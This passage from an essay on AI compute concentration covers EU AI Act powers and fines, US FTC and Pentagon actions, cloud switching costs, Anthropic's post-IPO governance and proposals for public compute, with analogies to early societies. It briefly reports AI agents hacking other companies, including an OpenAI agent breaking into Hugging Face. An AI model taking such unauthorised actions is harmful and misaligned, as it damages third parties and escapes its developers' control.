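The last objection is that cheap AI could spread power instead of concentrating it. Schneier and Sanders point to Chinese developers making strong models smaller, and to people running free models on their own computers. They think demand for huge data centres may even decline, as demand for fibre-optic cable did after the boom of the early 2000s. Wide access would help people who want to check a government budget, prepare a lawsuit or start a business against a larger rival. It would help them less in a confrontation with the police, because a free model would not give them drones, and the government could run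 the same model on many more chips.

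## Checks on those who own compute

Unlike the people who built the first government at Uruk, anyone who builds a data centre today is subject from the first day to a state with courts, tax collectors and an army.

A company that holds a large share of compute could use it to get its way with customers and politicians while obeying the law. A government could take control of that compute and use it against its own people. Or the two could work together, with companies supplying AI and officials supplying police, contracts and protection from competitors. A check on companies may not restrain a government, and can even strengthen it, as when ministers gain the power to commandeer a data centre.

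### European powers over models

According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act, has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, since 2 August 2026. It can also restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

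The fines are small compared with what developers spend. The Act bases the maximum fine on the previous year's turnover, and Anthropic's revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year in November 2025. If the Commission fined Anthropic in 2026, it could take at most about $270 million, which the company spent on compute every two and a half days in the third quarter. The limit would rise to about $1.5 billion in 2027 because of rapid sales growth, equal to two weeks of compute.

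Keeping a model off the European market would hurt a developer much more. It would also hurt Europeans who relied on the model, and the EU has only about 5 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity for building a replacement.

The first test of these powers concerns AI agents that hacked other companies. In July an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) covered the test in October. In early December the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, and *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it could open formal investigations that month.

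Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. But it also requires developers of the most capable models to manage serious risks during development, which gives the Commission an argument that such incidents are covered. This matters because companies keep their strongest models in-house for a time and use them for research. If the exemption covers those models, the Commission has power over the models developers sell but little over those they use internally.

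The Commission also has few people to do the work. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the Commission's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, whereas OpenAI alone had about 770 employees three years earlier. The Act also exempts military and national security uses, so it offers no protection against a government that uses a company's AI for those purposes.

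### American enforcement and emergency powers

American regulators can use older laws that were not written for AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so it could punish a developer that misled customers about its safeguards. In 2019 it fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking earlier promises about privacy. That was about 9 per cent of Facebook's revenue the year before, three times the share that the EU can take under the AI Act. But the FTC needs a false claim or harm to consumers, so it cannot act against a company just for owning a great deal of compute.

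The FTC also enforces competition law. In a staff report, the FTC (2025) examined the partnerships between the largest cloud companies and AI developers, such as Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic. Staff warned that these deals could make it harder for developers to change supplier and could give cloud companies sensitive information about the developers. Staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

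Competition cases are also slow. The FTC sued Facebook in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and lost in November 2025, partly because TikTok had since changed the market. If the world's compute kept tripling every year, it would grow 243-fold during a five-year case.

A government can act much faster as a customer or in an emergency. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth, the defence secretary, threatened to use the Defense Production Act, then declared the company a supply-chain risk, which endangered its business with defence contractors. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measure, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order.

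Within weeks, the government had put more pressure on a developer than a competition case might in years. But the limits Anthropic was defending would have protected people from the government. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within about a day of the breakdown with Anthropic. Competition between suppliers, which usually protects customers, made it easier for the Pentagon to do without Anthropic.

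### What it costs to switch

A cloud company can overcharge a customer only up to the point where leaving becomes cheaper. If a rival would charge R a year, moving costs M once, and the customer plans T years ahead, the most the present supplier can charge is

highest price = R + M/T

If the rival charges $8 million a year, moving costs $6 million and the customer looks three years ahead, the supplier can charge up to $10 million a year, a quarter more than its rival. If moving cost only $1.5 million, the limit would be $8.5 million. Rulers faced the same kind of limit on what they could take from farmers who could move to the hills.

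The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1 per cent of customers of ordinary cloud services switched provider in a year, and it is now concerned about how hard Microsoft makes it to change business software (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*). In an American survey covered in *Businesses are being steered to Azure by financial penalties* (Woollacott, 2026), technology managers gave avoiding extra fees as their main reason for choosing Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Managers negotiating over price have some reason to give that answer, but the low switching rate is consistent with it.

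European officials are trying to lower the cost of switching cloud companies. From January 2027, the EU's Data Act bans these companies from charging customers to switch. Hale (2026), in *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*, reports that the two companies may also become "gatekeepers", the EU's term for large platforms with special duties towards their customers and competitors. Gatekeepers can be fined up to 10 per cent of turnover. Neither measure increases the supply of chips, so in a shortage, low switching costs won't protect customers if rivals have nothing to rent out.

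Frontier developers are better placed than most customers to buy computing from several suppliers. Microsoft once had the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, but in 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle, $38 billion from Amazon and another $250 billion from Microsoft. Engineers still have to adapt their software to each kind of chip, which is why Anthropic's ability to use four kinds is valuable.

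Companies that buy answers from an AI model can often switch to another by changing a little software and testing the results. Switching is harder once they have built their work around one developer's agents. Open-weight models also limit prices. If a paid model is worth $100 a month to a worker, and a free one is worth $80 but needs $10 of rented computing, the paid model's developer can charge at most $30. If the free model were worth only $50, the limit would be $60.

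A developer cannot take back a model that someone has downloaded, so a downloaded copy is safer than a contract. But the copy loses value as better models appear, and users depend on somebody publishing new ones.

### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

A company's own rules could stop its leaders from misusing compute. Anthropic's rules are unusually elaborate, and it had to disclose many of them before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) and *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describe the main ones.

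| Group | What it can decide | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No authority over daily management or strategy |
| Seven founders, through one special share | 50.1% of general votes, enough to elect the other three directors | Most of them must agree |
| Public shareholders | Up to 49.9% of general votes | Usually outvoted by the founders |
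| Amazon, Google and other partners | Almost no votes | Influence through contracts |
| Employees, through special shares | Votes on a few matters | No general vote from these shares |

If the founders cannot reach a majority decision, their votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. Their voting share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

The four directors elected by the trust are a majority of the board, so they could forbid the release of a model they think is too dangerous, or dismiss a chief executive who wants to release it. The founders could not use their special share to vote these directors out. But the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on such a release, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar he interviewed, had seen no explicit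 rule that gives the decision to the board.

The majority also depends on the trust filling its seats. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the four was vacant in early October, which left three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders. Under the charter in force before the share sale, the chief executive could break a tie. The trustees can prevent such a tie by filling the vacant seat.

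The founders could also challenge the trust itself. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it. When the trust began, Anthropic described in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* "failsafe" rules that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. It called the design an experiment that might need correcting. According to loops, the trust agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check how large a majority is needed.

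The trust exists to protect people outside the company, but they cannot go to court to make it do its job. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article by lawyers who helped to design the trust, the company and long-standing groups of stockholders can enforce the agreement.

Much therefore depends on the trustees, who choose their own successors. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The four current trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

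OpenAI gives a safety committee the explicit right to halt a release. The committee belongs to the non-profit foundation that appoints the company's directors, but Stokel-Walker notes that many people sit on the boards of both the foundation and the company. The chief executive or a deputy decides on a release first, so the committee has to be willing to overrule them. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but it could not make the decision last.

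Investors have little direct control over Anthropic. Shareholders who dislike a decision can sell their shares, but the company keeps the money it raised. The share sale left Anthropic with about $117 billion, and it owes about $70.7 billion under its contracts in the year from October 2026. At that rate, the money would last about 20 months. Investors will have more influence if Anthropic needs to raise money again, which is likely because its commitments total roughly $900 billion.

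### Ways to spread access

One proposal is for governments to own compute and share it among universities, small companies and public services. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer that opened in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. If each is equivalent to about one H100, together they equal roughly 0.3 per cent of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of that year. Renting a tenth of OpenAI's total would have cost about $3 billion a year at late-2024 prices.

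Public compute at its present scale can support research and help train people who might check the companies' claims, but it cannot compete with the frontier developers. At a much larger scale, it would let officials decide whose projects went ahead, and a government could divert the chips to its police or army. An independent body could allocate the computing time, though ministers would still control its budget.

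Another approach is to require developers to report large projects. The EU presumes that a model poses serious risks if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 of the relevant calculations a second, and training might achieve 40 per cent of that, so 10,000 of them would reach the threshold in about a month. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a higher reporting threshold for training runs, 10^26 calculations, and also required companies to report any cluster of roughly 100,000 H100s or more. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

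Training thresholds go out of date as algorithms improve. If algorithms keep improving at their past rate, a model that needed 10^25 calculations to train in 2024 would need only an eighth as many two years later, and would fall below the threshold. That matters if the concern is what a model can do, though it may not if the concern is who leads the field. The thresholds also don't limit how many copies of a model a company can run after training. Requiring companies to report their computing clusters deals better with that problem, but it also gives the government a list of the places it would need to control, much as taxing grain required officials to find out who was growing it.

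A more forceful approach would limit what cloud companies may do. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman proposed rules such as separating cloud businesses from businesses that build on them and requiring suppliers to treat customers alike. Equal treatment would address Anthropic's worry that its suppliers will favor their own models. Separation would go further, since Google could no longer divert chips from cloud customers to its own laboratory.

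The main argument against separation or a cap on size is that some work needs many chips in one place. A developer that lost half its compute would also do research more slowly, even with the same staff. Medical and scientific advances might arrive later, and a country that imposed the limit alone might fall behind its rivals. People who think AI is advancing too fast to control would see some of that delay as a benefit.

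These rules would also need a regulator strong enough to inspect the largest companies and break them up. Equal treatment seems the least risky to try first, because it protects smaller developers without giving officials the chips or limiting the size of clusters. But it would be hard to enforce in a shortage, when a supplier can always find a reason to deliver to one customer later than another.

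### Leaving and levelling in early societies

Switching suppliers resembles a farmer's escape from a ruler's valley, since both limit what the stronger side can take. But a farmer who reached the hills left the ruler's taxes and soldiers behind, while a company that moves from Amazon to Google remains, with its employees, under the same government.

Early farmers' outside option also depended mostly on land and weather, while AI customers' options depend on other companies. A competitor can stop publishing its models, run out of chips or agree to a merger. But lawmakers can make it cheaper to change supplier, whereas no one could improve an Egyptian farmer's options when the rain failed in Sinai.

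The comparison with levelling customs is weaker. The Ju/'hoansi could belittle a boastful hunter because everyone knew him and no one depended on him alone for food. People who rely on a handful of AI companies cannot influence the founders in this way. When farmers in the Carpathian Basin split a village, each group could start again on new fields, but the two halves of a large computing cluster cannot do everything the whole could.

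People who give away their wealth do not necessarily give up their authority, either. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to donate 80 per cent of their shares, but Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away 98 per cent and keep their say over the controlling vote. New Guinea's big men also gave away much of their wealth, but they had no special share to protect their position when people stopped following them.
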